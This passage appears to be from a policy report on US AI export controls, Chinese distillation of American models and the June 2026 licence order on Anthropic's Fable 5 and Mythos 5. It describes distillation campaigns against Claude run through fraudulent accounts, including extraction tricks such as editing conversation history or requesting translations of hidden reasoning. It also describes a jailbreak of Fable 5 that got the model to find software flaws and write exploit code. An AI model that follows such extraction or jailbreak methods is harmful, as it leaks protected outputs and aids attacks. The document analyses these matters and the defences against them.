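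BIS took some smaller steps in between. In May 2025 it warned cloud companies that they might need a licence if they knew a Chinese customer was training models for weapons or military intelligence, but the warning did not cover ordinary commercial training. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report, reports that the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. BIS acted before the bill became law.

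Individual investigations were also slow. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers, and authorities suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that June. According to ABC News, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Commerce had been late to restrict the shipments. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to protect relations with China.

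The delay also ended in an unusual way. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned a week before the rule appeared, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen another agency write a BIS rule.

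All this suggests that drafting was not the main obstacle. The rule also needed no new law. BIS required a licence for chips going to a data center that would rent them to Chinese companies, rather than declaring the rental itself an export. It could probably have tried this in 2023.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) applies to data centers anywhere in the world. A seller needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data center supplying a "significant" volume of computation to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The bureau will decide applications case by case. If a data center takes on such customers later, its owner or operator then needs a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation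 systems that online shops and social media companies use.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, the summed scores of all the chips involved. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit covers a single data center or a group of linked ones. An operator therefore cannot avoid it by spreading one customer's work over several connected buildings. Using the H100's score, the limit comes to

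12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760

The number of H100s that fit under the limit is close to Huxiu's figure of about 750. Newer chips score higher, so fewer fit. Nvidia's B200 scores about 36,000, so roughly 330 fit.

A cluster of 760 H100s is small by the standards of the leading developers but still useful. Training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which do AI calculations as fast as H100s. Spread over 760 chips, that is about 3,700 hours, or five months. If training methods improve sixfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a developer using the same cluster a year later could reach the same result in under a month. Because the limit is fixed, it will restrict developers less each year unless BIS lowers it.

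The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that they will be diverted to China. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the seller files certain reports. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. This standing authority should make the rule quicker to update if diversion shifts to another country.

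Data centers that were already supplying significant computation to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Operators that ignore the deadline face "future export restrictions", which may worry those planning to buy more chips but are a weaker threat to those that already have all they need. Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments contestable, so operators may challenge them.

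The public can comment until January 19, 2027, two months after the rule took effect. That leaves BIS 29 days to correct any mistakes before the deadline for existing services. Shipments in transit on November 19 have until December 21 to arrive, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of an analysis by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

The 37 months in the table end on the date the rule took effect. Enforcement for existing services cannot start before the February deadline, so policy latency will be at least 40 months for the data centers that Chinese developers already use.

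### The slow repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule

The November 2026 rule also repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security had published in January 2025, days before President Joe Biden left office. The AI Diffusion Rule extended the chip licence requirement to the whole world and added a control on the weights of some advanced models. Close allies would have faced few limits, but most other countries would each have been limited to importing the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s through 2027 unless they qualified for more.

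Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the rule. Two days before the deadline, after protests from industry and foreign governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. BIS did not formally rescind it until November 19, 2026.

The government took four months to stop applying the rule and another 18 to remove it from the regulations. The announcement had most of the practical effect, and BIS confirms that it never enforced the rule. If the only aim was to spare companies the burden, the correction was fairly quick.

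The further 18 months still caused confusion. The Diffusion Rule had restated some earlier BIS guidance along with its new requirements, and Morrison Foerster describes a lack of clarity about which of those parts remained valid. When BIS repealed the rule, it kept some provisions, including a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of its rule on foreign-made chips, so a company that had treated the entire document as void in 2025 would have been wrong.

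It is also unclear how much of the Diffusion Rule was a mistake. Its worldwide requirement would have covered chips going to Malaysia and Indonesia from May 2025. The administration dropped it, then introduced a licence requirement for those countries 18 months later. Critics of the Diffusion Rule can reply that the new version covers five countries rather than nearly all, but the data centers that worried BIS in 2026 had been buying chips in the meantime.

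### Whether late controls still bind

A late chip control can work better than a late ban on a model anyone can already download. Chips are physical goods that their owners keep for several years, and a developer that wants to stay near the frontier has to keep buying more.

Suppose two developers start with 10,000 chips each, and each doubles its stock every year. If one loses access to new chips immediately, after three years it has 10,000 and its rival has 80,000, an eightfold gap. If the control takes effect a year late, the restricted developer has 20,000 and the gap is fourfold. If that developer also anticipates the rule and stockpiles an additional year's supply, it has 40,000 and the gap is twofold.

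Chinese companies appear to rent enough computing power for the 2026 rule to still matter. Huxiu cites an estimate that they could remotely use the equivalent of about one million H100s, roughly 75% of it in Southeast Asia. In Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, data centers' computing load grew from 10 megawatts in 2021 to 900 in 2025. If the estimate is roughly right, the gap was far larger in 2026 than when BIS acknowledged it, and would have been easier to close earlier.

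The rule had some immediate effects. Moonshot reportedly gave up a $150 million lease on Nvidia B300 chips in Indonesia, and lenders froze loans to some projects in Southeast Asia. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026) reports that Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, warned that the rule could affect its plans for data centers abroad. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes developers under pressure from both the chip rule and American efforts against distillation.

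Chinese developers were short of computing power even before this. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers after it released Kimi K3 because it could not serve them. *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (Lim, 2026) reports that DeepSeek began cutting off long conversations for non-paying users in November 2026, and that those users also noticed daily caps. ByteDance has to split its chips between training models and serving the more than 200 million daily users of its Doubao chatbot. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

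Export controls explain only part of these shortages. A chatbot with 200 million daily users would strain any company's supply, and American developers run short too. DeepSeek trains its models inside China, so a rule on foreign data centers that was only days old probably did not cause its November limits. There is good evidence that computing power limits what Chinese companies can do, but much weaker evidence of how much of the shortage each rule has caused.

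Smuggling weakens all the rules. SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would power about a million H100s, or fewer of the newer chips, which use more power. That is about as much computing power as Chinese companies could reportedly rent abroad. The remote-access rule doesn't affect chips already in China, although the licence requirement for the five countries may slow the arrival of more.

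Chinese companies are also replacing Nvidia's chips with their own. Huxiu reports that DeepSeek ran the later stages of training for its V4-Pro model on about 1,000 Huawei Ascend 910C chips. Those stages usually take much less computation than the main training run, so this is only modest evidence that Huawei can replace Nvidia. Alibaba calls its new Zhenwu V900 the most powerful AI chip in China, and the company's capital spending rose 60% in a year. The city of Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia plans 800 megawatts of data centers, and builders delivered the first 120 megawatts within a year.

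SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to move training back to China and run the finished models in foreign data centers. Serving users does not require one large cluster, so a company could rent from several data centers and keep each rental below the chip limit, provided the data centers are not linked.

The controls seem to have limited Chinese developers' computing power without keeping any particular capability from them for long. The recent lag of around half a year might have been shorter without any controls, and it might have been longer if the US had set a bandwidth limit that Nvidia could not design around or adopted a remote-access rule in 2023. The months after February 17, 2027, will provide a clearer test, because Chinese developers are due to lose access to both imports of the best chips and most large-scale rental of them for the first time.

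## Distillation and Chinese open-weight models

Chip controls do not directly stop a developer from distilling a stronger model, because the developer can collect the model's answers through ordinary accounts with its provider. American companies and officials have accused Chinese developers of doing this to American models on an industrial scale. The accusations began in January 2025, and distillation was still legal in November 2026.

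### How distillation works

Distillation uses a strong "teacher" model to train a "student". The developer writes a large set of questions, sends them to the teacher and collects the answers. It throws out the bad ones and trains the student to reproduce the rest. If x is a question and y₁, y₂, … are the tokens of the teacher's answer, training adjusts the student to reduce

−Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

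where p is the probability that the student assigns to each token, given the ones before it. The sum is small when the student would probably have written the same answer itself.

A teacher model's reasoning is often more useful for training a student model than the final answer, because the student can learn from the intermediate steps how to work through similar problems. The teacher can also write practice tasks or grade the student's attempts at them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how DeepSeek used Claude, Anthropic's model, for this kind of grading.

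A small set of examples can be useful for distillation. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had a cheaper OpenAI model translate them, producing 10,750 examples in two languages for training one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

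Distillation costs less than developing capabilities from scratch because the teacher model's developer has already paid for the failed experiments. DeepSeek compared the two approaches in its 2025 paper on R1, its first widely known reasoning model. A model with 32 billion parameters scored 47% on a hard mathematics competition after trial-and-error training alone, while a model of the same size trained on R1's answers scored 72.6%.

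The student model learns from the teacher's answers to its developer's questions, so abilities those questions don't exercise may not carry over. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the benefits "very jagged", saying they can be massive for a skill the developer has no training process for, while much of the other use is routine cleaning and rewriting of data. Safeguards also transfer poorly, since a distiller has little reason to collect the teacher's refusals. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

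### The allegations

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025. Nine days later, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, but gave no details. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, said the same week that there was "substantial evidence" of this. The US government therefore noticed the problem almost immediately, and the later delay came from deciding how to respond.

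DeepSeek denied the central charge. It told the reviewers of its R1 paper, which *Nature* published that September, that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models. The company acknowledged that the underlying model had trained on web pages, some of which contained AI-written text.

Google and Anthropic made much more detailed allegations in February 2026. Google reported an attack that sent 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare. Anthropic reported more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with ordinary customers' requests.

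Anthropic traced the campaigns using internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies that had seen the same behaviour. Outsiders cannot check most of this, and Anthropic competes with the accused companies and advocates chip controls. But it gave specific details, including account data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

In a memo on April 23, 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" distillation. He promised to share information with American developers and help them coordinate. According to ASIS International, the administration was also exploring ways to hold the foreign companies accountable. Lawfare dismissed the plan as "governmental fist-shaking". The timing was awkward. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI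 secrets* (2026) reported that President Trump was due in Beijing the next month to seek economic concessions.

The dispute intensified in July, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Kratsios said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model and had used Nvidia GB300 chips in Thailand. The US bars the sale of these chips to Chinese companies. *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed and argued for embracing Chinese AI. Moonshot published K3's weights on July 27. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reports that K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, was the largest open-weight model so far. Moonshot had not disclosed which chips it used for training.

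In a joint advisory on September 8, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies described distillation as the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement", and said the Chinese government likely knows about it. They also called DeepSeek's often-quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

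The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. Neither can have contributed to the original R1 or V3, although DeepSeek could have used them to train later models. The error does not refute the main accusation, but it is a reason not to rely on the advisory's details without other evidence.

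Two days later, Anthropic reported distillation campaigns by seven Chinese labs. The largest, which it attributed to operators affiliated with Alibaba, involved 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* adds that the traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, from more than 3,500 accounts. Anthropic also accused DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot of feeding Claude their own users' conversations, some of which contained sensitive information from companies and state-affiliated users.

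### The Chinese position

At talks in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese officials defended distillation to US Commerce Department officials as a standard technique in AI development. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments, according to a US official cited by AsiaOne.

They have a reasonable point about the technique itself. American developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, as Anthropic acknowledges. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models to build competitors, but breaking a contract is different from breaking a criminal law. Authors and publishers have also sued American developers for training on their work without permission. The case against the Chinese campaigns is stronger on stolen credit cards, fake identities and users who never agreed to share their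 conversations.

Beijing encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for Chinese manufacturers, though the government documents that Reuters reviewed do not tell companies to distil American models. President Xi Jinping also supports open models, and in July 2026 he called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". But in the same speech he called for "security and controllability", and Webster (2026) concludes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that China has not yet decided how to balance the two. China could itself end the open releases that worry Washington.

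### Countermeasures and the speed of response

Anthropic's main defence against distillation is to protect the model's reasoning. It trained one student model on complete reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries of it. The first scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, and the second scored 71.8%. 许 describes these tests and three layers of protection in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* ("Anthropic reports progress against distillation").

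The first layer limits what customers can do with a record of Claude's reasoning. In a long conversation, a customer's software normally sends the earlier messages back to the model with each new message. A distiller can repeatedly change the messages around a piece of protected reasoning to try to make Claude reveal it. Accounts created after August 31, 2026, cannot make these changes on several of Anthropic's newer models. Anthropic says the restriction covers every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

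A second layer uses classifiers, smaller models that look for attempts to extract the reasoning, such as a request to translate it into another language. To discourage repeated attempts, a third layer tightens usage limits on accounts that keep trying, and since September 24 Anthropic has charged for some of the requests it blocks.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that the company's defences cut the data distillers harvested by about 90 to 99%. Anthropic made this estimate itself and can count only the extraction it detects. Distillers can still use data they collected earlier, train on summaries, or move to a provider with weaker defences.

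| Response | Date | Months after OpenAI's allegation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic reports three campaigns | February 2026 | 13 |
| White House memo | April 2026 | 15 |
| Three agencies' advisory | September 2026 | 19 |
| Anthropic reports a 90–99% fall | October 2026 | 20 |

Companies were not much quicker than the government to respond publicly, probably in part because distillers are paying customers. Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by turning them away. Its February defences evidently did not deter distillers, since it counted over nine times as many exchanges in the Alibaba campaign alone as it had reported from the three earlier campaigns combined.

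Anthropic could change its own product without making a rule, and by October it was banning some accounts within two hours of an attack. The memo and the advisory gave companies information and advice but did not make distillation illegal. Policy latency had passed 21 months by mid-November 2026 and was still growing, while MiniMax had needed less than 24 hours to redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model.

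Quick private action can also harm legitimate customers. Anthropic puts its classifiers' false-alarm rate below 0.1%, which could mean up to 1,000 wrongly blocked requests in every million legitimate ones, and it may charge for the blocked requests. The NSA, CISA and FBI also advised companies to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation, so a legitimate customer under suspicion would get worse answers without knowing it.

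### The debate over a ban

Kimi K3 also revived an older proposal to ban Chinese models. Uko (2026) reported on July 20 that officials were citing cybersecurity, in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open-Weight Models* reports that some officials also suggested export controls and other restrictions as retaliation for distillation.

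The security argument is that users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards. American officials also worry about military use. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), another Reuters investigation, found researchers using answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train Chinese defence systems. But a ban on American use of Chinese models would do little about either danger, because attackers abroad could still download the weights and the Chinese military could still distil American models.

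The economic arguments support a ban better. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "open source is not open season on American IP". *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) argues that Chinese companies give the weights away to sell the products around them and make customers dependent, as Huawei did in telecommunications. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser now at OpenAI, argued that free models discourage investment in the frontier.

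The International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds* replies that free substitutes are little threat if customers still value frontier models enough to pay for them, and that if they don't, customers have judged that those models aren't worth the extra price. This is a good answer to Ball if both developers paid for their own research, but a weaker one if the free model's developer took much of its training data from the company it undercuts.

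Opponents also warned that a ban would stifle innovation and encourage monopolies. Tech Policy Press called a ban "a terrible idea" but argued for a milder option, giving developers of open models the same duties to reduce risks as developers of closed ones. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wanted the US to develop safer open models to give users an alternative to the Chinese ones.

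No general ban had followed by October, probably in part because a ban would be nearly impossible to enforce against a file that people had already copied. Industry had campaigned hard against restrictions, and the administration had been preparing to receive Xi at the White House on September 24. The law was also uncertain. Vagle (2026) notes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether model weights count as speech, which the US Constitution protects.

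### What export law can still reach

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. The useful chokepoints therefore mostly come before publication: the chips and rented computing power used to train a model, access to a teacher model, and weights that a developer has kept private.

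The US has tried to control each of these. Its chip rules cover the first, and have included remote access since November 2026. In June 2026, the Commerce Department required a licence for foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. According to Lawfare, this was the first time it had applied export controls to an AI model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled some private weights but excluded published ones.

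That exclusion was partly practical. A licence requires an identifiable exporter to get permission before sending something to an identifiable customer, but anyone can pass on a published file. Just Security argues that controls on open models would force their developers to check every customer, which would end open access while doing little about domestic misuse.

Export law is also poorly suited to controlling a model like Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot published from China, because the law mainly governs what leaves the United States. Stopping Americans from downloading the weights would take some other legal power. The Commerce Department can still restrict what American companies sell to such a model's developer. It put Zhipu, now called Z.ai, on its Entity List in January 2025, so exporters needed a licence to supply it. Z.ai nevertheless released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, one day after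 the order on Anthropic's models.

A government can still regulate companies that run the largest published models. At four bits per parameter, K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up

2.8 × 10¹² × 0.5 bytes = 1,400 gigabytes

An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so just holding the model in memory takes 18 of them. Until smaller models are as capable, most people would have to use a hosting company, which their government could license or inspect under domestic law.

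### Whether distillation explains the catch-up

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. But two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Some evidence supports the official's view. Kimi K2.5 caught up with GPT-5 faster than algorithmic progress alone would predict. The companies also paid for enormous numbers of exchanges, which they probably would not have done if the data were useless. Anthropic says they concentrated on coding, tool use and reasoning, and its tests indicate that a student model benefits from seeing complete reasoning.

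The volume of data is hard to interpret. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek are trivial compared with the 14.8 trillion tokens of text on which DeepSeek trained V3, but a lot compared with the Shanghai project's 10,750 examples. A small set of good examples can improve a model that already has broad knowledge, but distillers need to build that model first.

This initial training takes chips and skilled engineers, as it did for DeepSeek-V3. Kratsios accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips as well as Fable's answers, so even by the White House's account, distillation alone was not enough. Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation also requires advanced chips. If so, chip controls limit distillation too, and rapid Chinese progress is weaker evidence that the controls have failed.

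China also has researchers who can make their own discoveries. In 2025 Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution found that more than half of the researchers behind DeepSeek's papers had never left China to study or work. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that Chinese labs have adapted to scarce hardware by improving their algorithms. With R1, for example, DeepSeek could not simply have copied o1's full reasoning, because OpenAI hid it from users, and DeepSeek published a training method that other researchers could try.

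The distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported grew greatly during 2026, yet the lag on Epoch's general index rose slightly. If distillation were the main cause of Chinese developers' progress, more of it should have shortened the lag. This comparison is rough, because the frontier was also advancing and the lag might have grown more without distillation. Open models did catch up somewhat in hacking, and Anthropic says Z.ai distilled American models' cyber capabilities. Distillation probably saved Chinese developers months on particular skills, especially coding and hacking, but the public evidence does not show that it was the main cause of their progress.

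Anthropic's countermeasures should provide a better test. If they work and other American developers adopt similar ones, models built on data collected after September 2026 should fall further behind in the skills that distillers targeted. Kimi K3.1 Pro was close behind the frontier when its weights came out in November, but it was probably released too early to show any effect, since Moonshot could have gathered most of its data before the new defences. The remote-access rule will complicate later comparisons because it restricts the same companies' computing power at almost the same time.

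## The June 2026 licence order on Anthropic's models

In June 2026, the US government restricted access to two of Anthropic's AI models three days after their launch, whereas it had taken 37 months to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to chips. It issued the order under a standing power that Congress had granted the Commerce Department in 2018, though lawyers dispute whether that power extends that far. The order lasted 18 days.

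Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few vetted partners could use it, to defend software. Anthropic had also limited access to Mythos 5's predecessor, Mythos Preview, in April.

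At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Mythos 5 or Fable 5 without a licence, wherever they were. The company reportedly had about 90 minutes to comply. It could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that night. On June 26, the Commerce Department allowed named partners to use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

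Policy latency was three days when measured from the launch, but about two months from the release of Mythos Preview, which had already shown much of the hacking ability that worried officials.

### How one letter could require a licence

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for exporting civilian technology that also has military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the Act through regulations. To change them, it normally drafts a rule, consults other departments and takes public comments. BIS can skip these steps by sending a company an is-informed letter, like the one Nvidia received in 2022.

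S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, confirmed to a House committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review. Kessler said the law did not require such a review. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but they do not have to approve an is-informed letter.

Early accounts of the order had to guess at its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* pointed to Commerce's power over exports that may help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. Bloomberg published the letter on June 16, and Lutnick had in fact cited two other provisions. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies them as follows:

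- Section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 Act, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the regulations, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Neither provision fits the order well. The regulation concerns particular countries, but Lutnick's letter covered every foreign person. Mayer Brown calls that breadth unprecedented but accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the finding of risk some factual basis. The 2018 Act has a procedure for identifying emerging technologies, which includes interagency and public notice steps. Four House members, two from each party, asked in a letter whether Commerce had followed those steps and, if not, why it thought it could skip them (Office of Rep.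 Liccardo, 2026).

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Commerce's case depended partly on the idea of a deemed export. If an American manufacturer gives controlled blueprints to a visiting Indian engineer in Ohio, the regulations treat this as an export to India. The rule covers anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident.

An Anthropic employee who can copy a model's weights is in much the same position as an engineer with blueprints. Customers are in a different position because they receive only the model's answers, while the weights stay on servers. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers three things that Commerce might be controlling: the weights, the answers or any access to the running model.

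Controlling the weights fits the law best, but it would leave ordinary customers unaffected and could deny access to some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. There is an arguable case for controlling dangerous answers, since the regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick's letter imposed the licence requirement on the models and did not mention particular answers.

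The order's coverage of access is the hardest part to defend. BIS's old opinions that cloud services are not exports were still on its website, and it had explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to a technology alone does not count as releasing it. The House bill on remote access also suggests that many legislators thought BIS lacked the power to control such access.

The best argument for Commerce is that access gives away some of the technology if customers can distil a model, meaning train a copy from its answers. Harvard Law Review replies with a comparison to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule exempts object code, even though engineers can, with difficulty, reconstruct something like the original source code from it. The comparison is fair, but Anthropic's own reports of distillation campaigns with millions of exchanges suggest that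 distilling a model is more practical than reconstructing a program.

Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court on June 23 to cancel the order. Commerce withdrew it a week later. BIS avoided the question in its November rule on remote access by licensing the chips themselves.

### The government's security case

The order followed a report from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and one of its computing suppliers. Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak") and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

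David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after Anthropic refused. An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) also described a failed request to pause. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps for a few weeks.

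The case for acting first is reasonable. If the jailbreak had unlocked Mythos 5's full abilities, attackers could have used them that weekend, and a public comment period would have been far too slow. Commerce could end an outage within days, but it could not undo an attack. Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* makes a version of this case from an export lawyer's point of view, which is to stop the transfer first and settle the technical merits afterwards.

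The technical case for the order was weak, at least on the public evidence. Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could also write the same exploit code, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot's line of open-weight models. If Anthropic is right, this ability had already spread before the order, and blocking Fable 5 could not contain it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed a letter supporting Anthropic.

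Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a great deal to lose, since it was valued at more than $900 billion and was preparing an initial public offering. Officials may also have had unpublished evidence. Kessler told the House committee that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. But Commerce never published it, and Anthropic says researchers at CAISI, the department's testing body, later agreed that both the original and the improved safeguards were extremely strong.

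### The charge of political leverage

Anthropic and the administration were in a bitter dispute before the June order. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. After the order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that each passing day proved the Pentagon was right to expel Anthropic. The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. Freifeld, reporting for Reuters, also quotes a person close to Anthropic who said the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

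Other facts suggest a sincere security concern. The warning came from Amazon, which stood to lose money if the warning damaged Anthropic. The government also asked OpenAI that month to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, though this was only a request, while Anthropic's order was backed by criminal penalties. Officials lifted the controls on Anthropic fairly quickly, which would be odd if they had aimed to cripple it.

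The public record does not establish whether the order was an honest mistake or a punishment, mainly because Commerce did not publish its reasons or show how it had compared Fable 5 with other models.

There is better evidence that the licence order gave the government leverage over the rest of the industry. On June 2, President Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to share their most advanced models with the government up to 30 days before release. The programme was voluntary and explicitly avoided licensing. In July, Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the programme. A developer could still decline, but it now had to consider the risk of a letter like Anthropic's.

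### What the speed cost

Anthropic said it had recalled a product used by hundreds of millions of people. In its June 12 post, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it complained that Lutnick gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. The letter did state a legal ground, the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, but an engineer could not tell from this what to fix.

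The order also cut off people defending computer systems. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that allied countries lost cyber capabilities. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and said it was a reason for Europe to build its own AI. Much of this damage looks avoidable. The reported jailbreak concerned Fable 5's safeguards, while Mythos 5's users were vetted partners who already had fewer safeguards to get around. Commerce could have exempted those partners on June 12 instead of waiting two weeks.

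Anthropic and the government then negotiated an end to the controls in private, talking nearly every day. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and address them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also flags more harmless coding requests.

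If the order was a mistake, it was corrected quickly, in 18 days, compared with the 22 months before BIS repealed the AI Diffusion Rule. But the quick correction depended on Anthropic being rich and having staff who could meet officials every day. A smaller developer might have waited much longer, because the letter's requirements would last until BIS replaced or cancelled them, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

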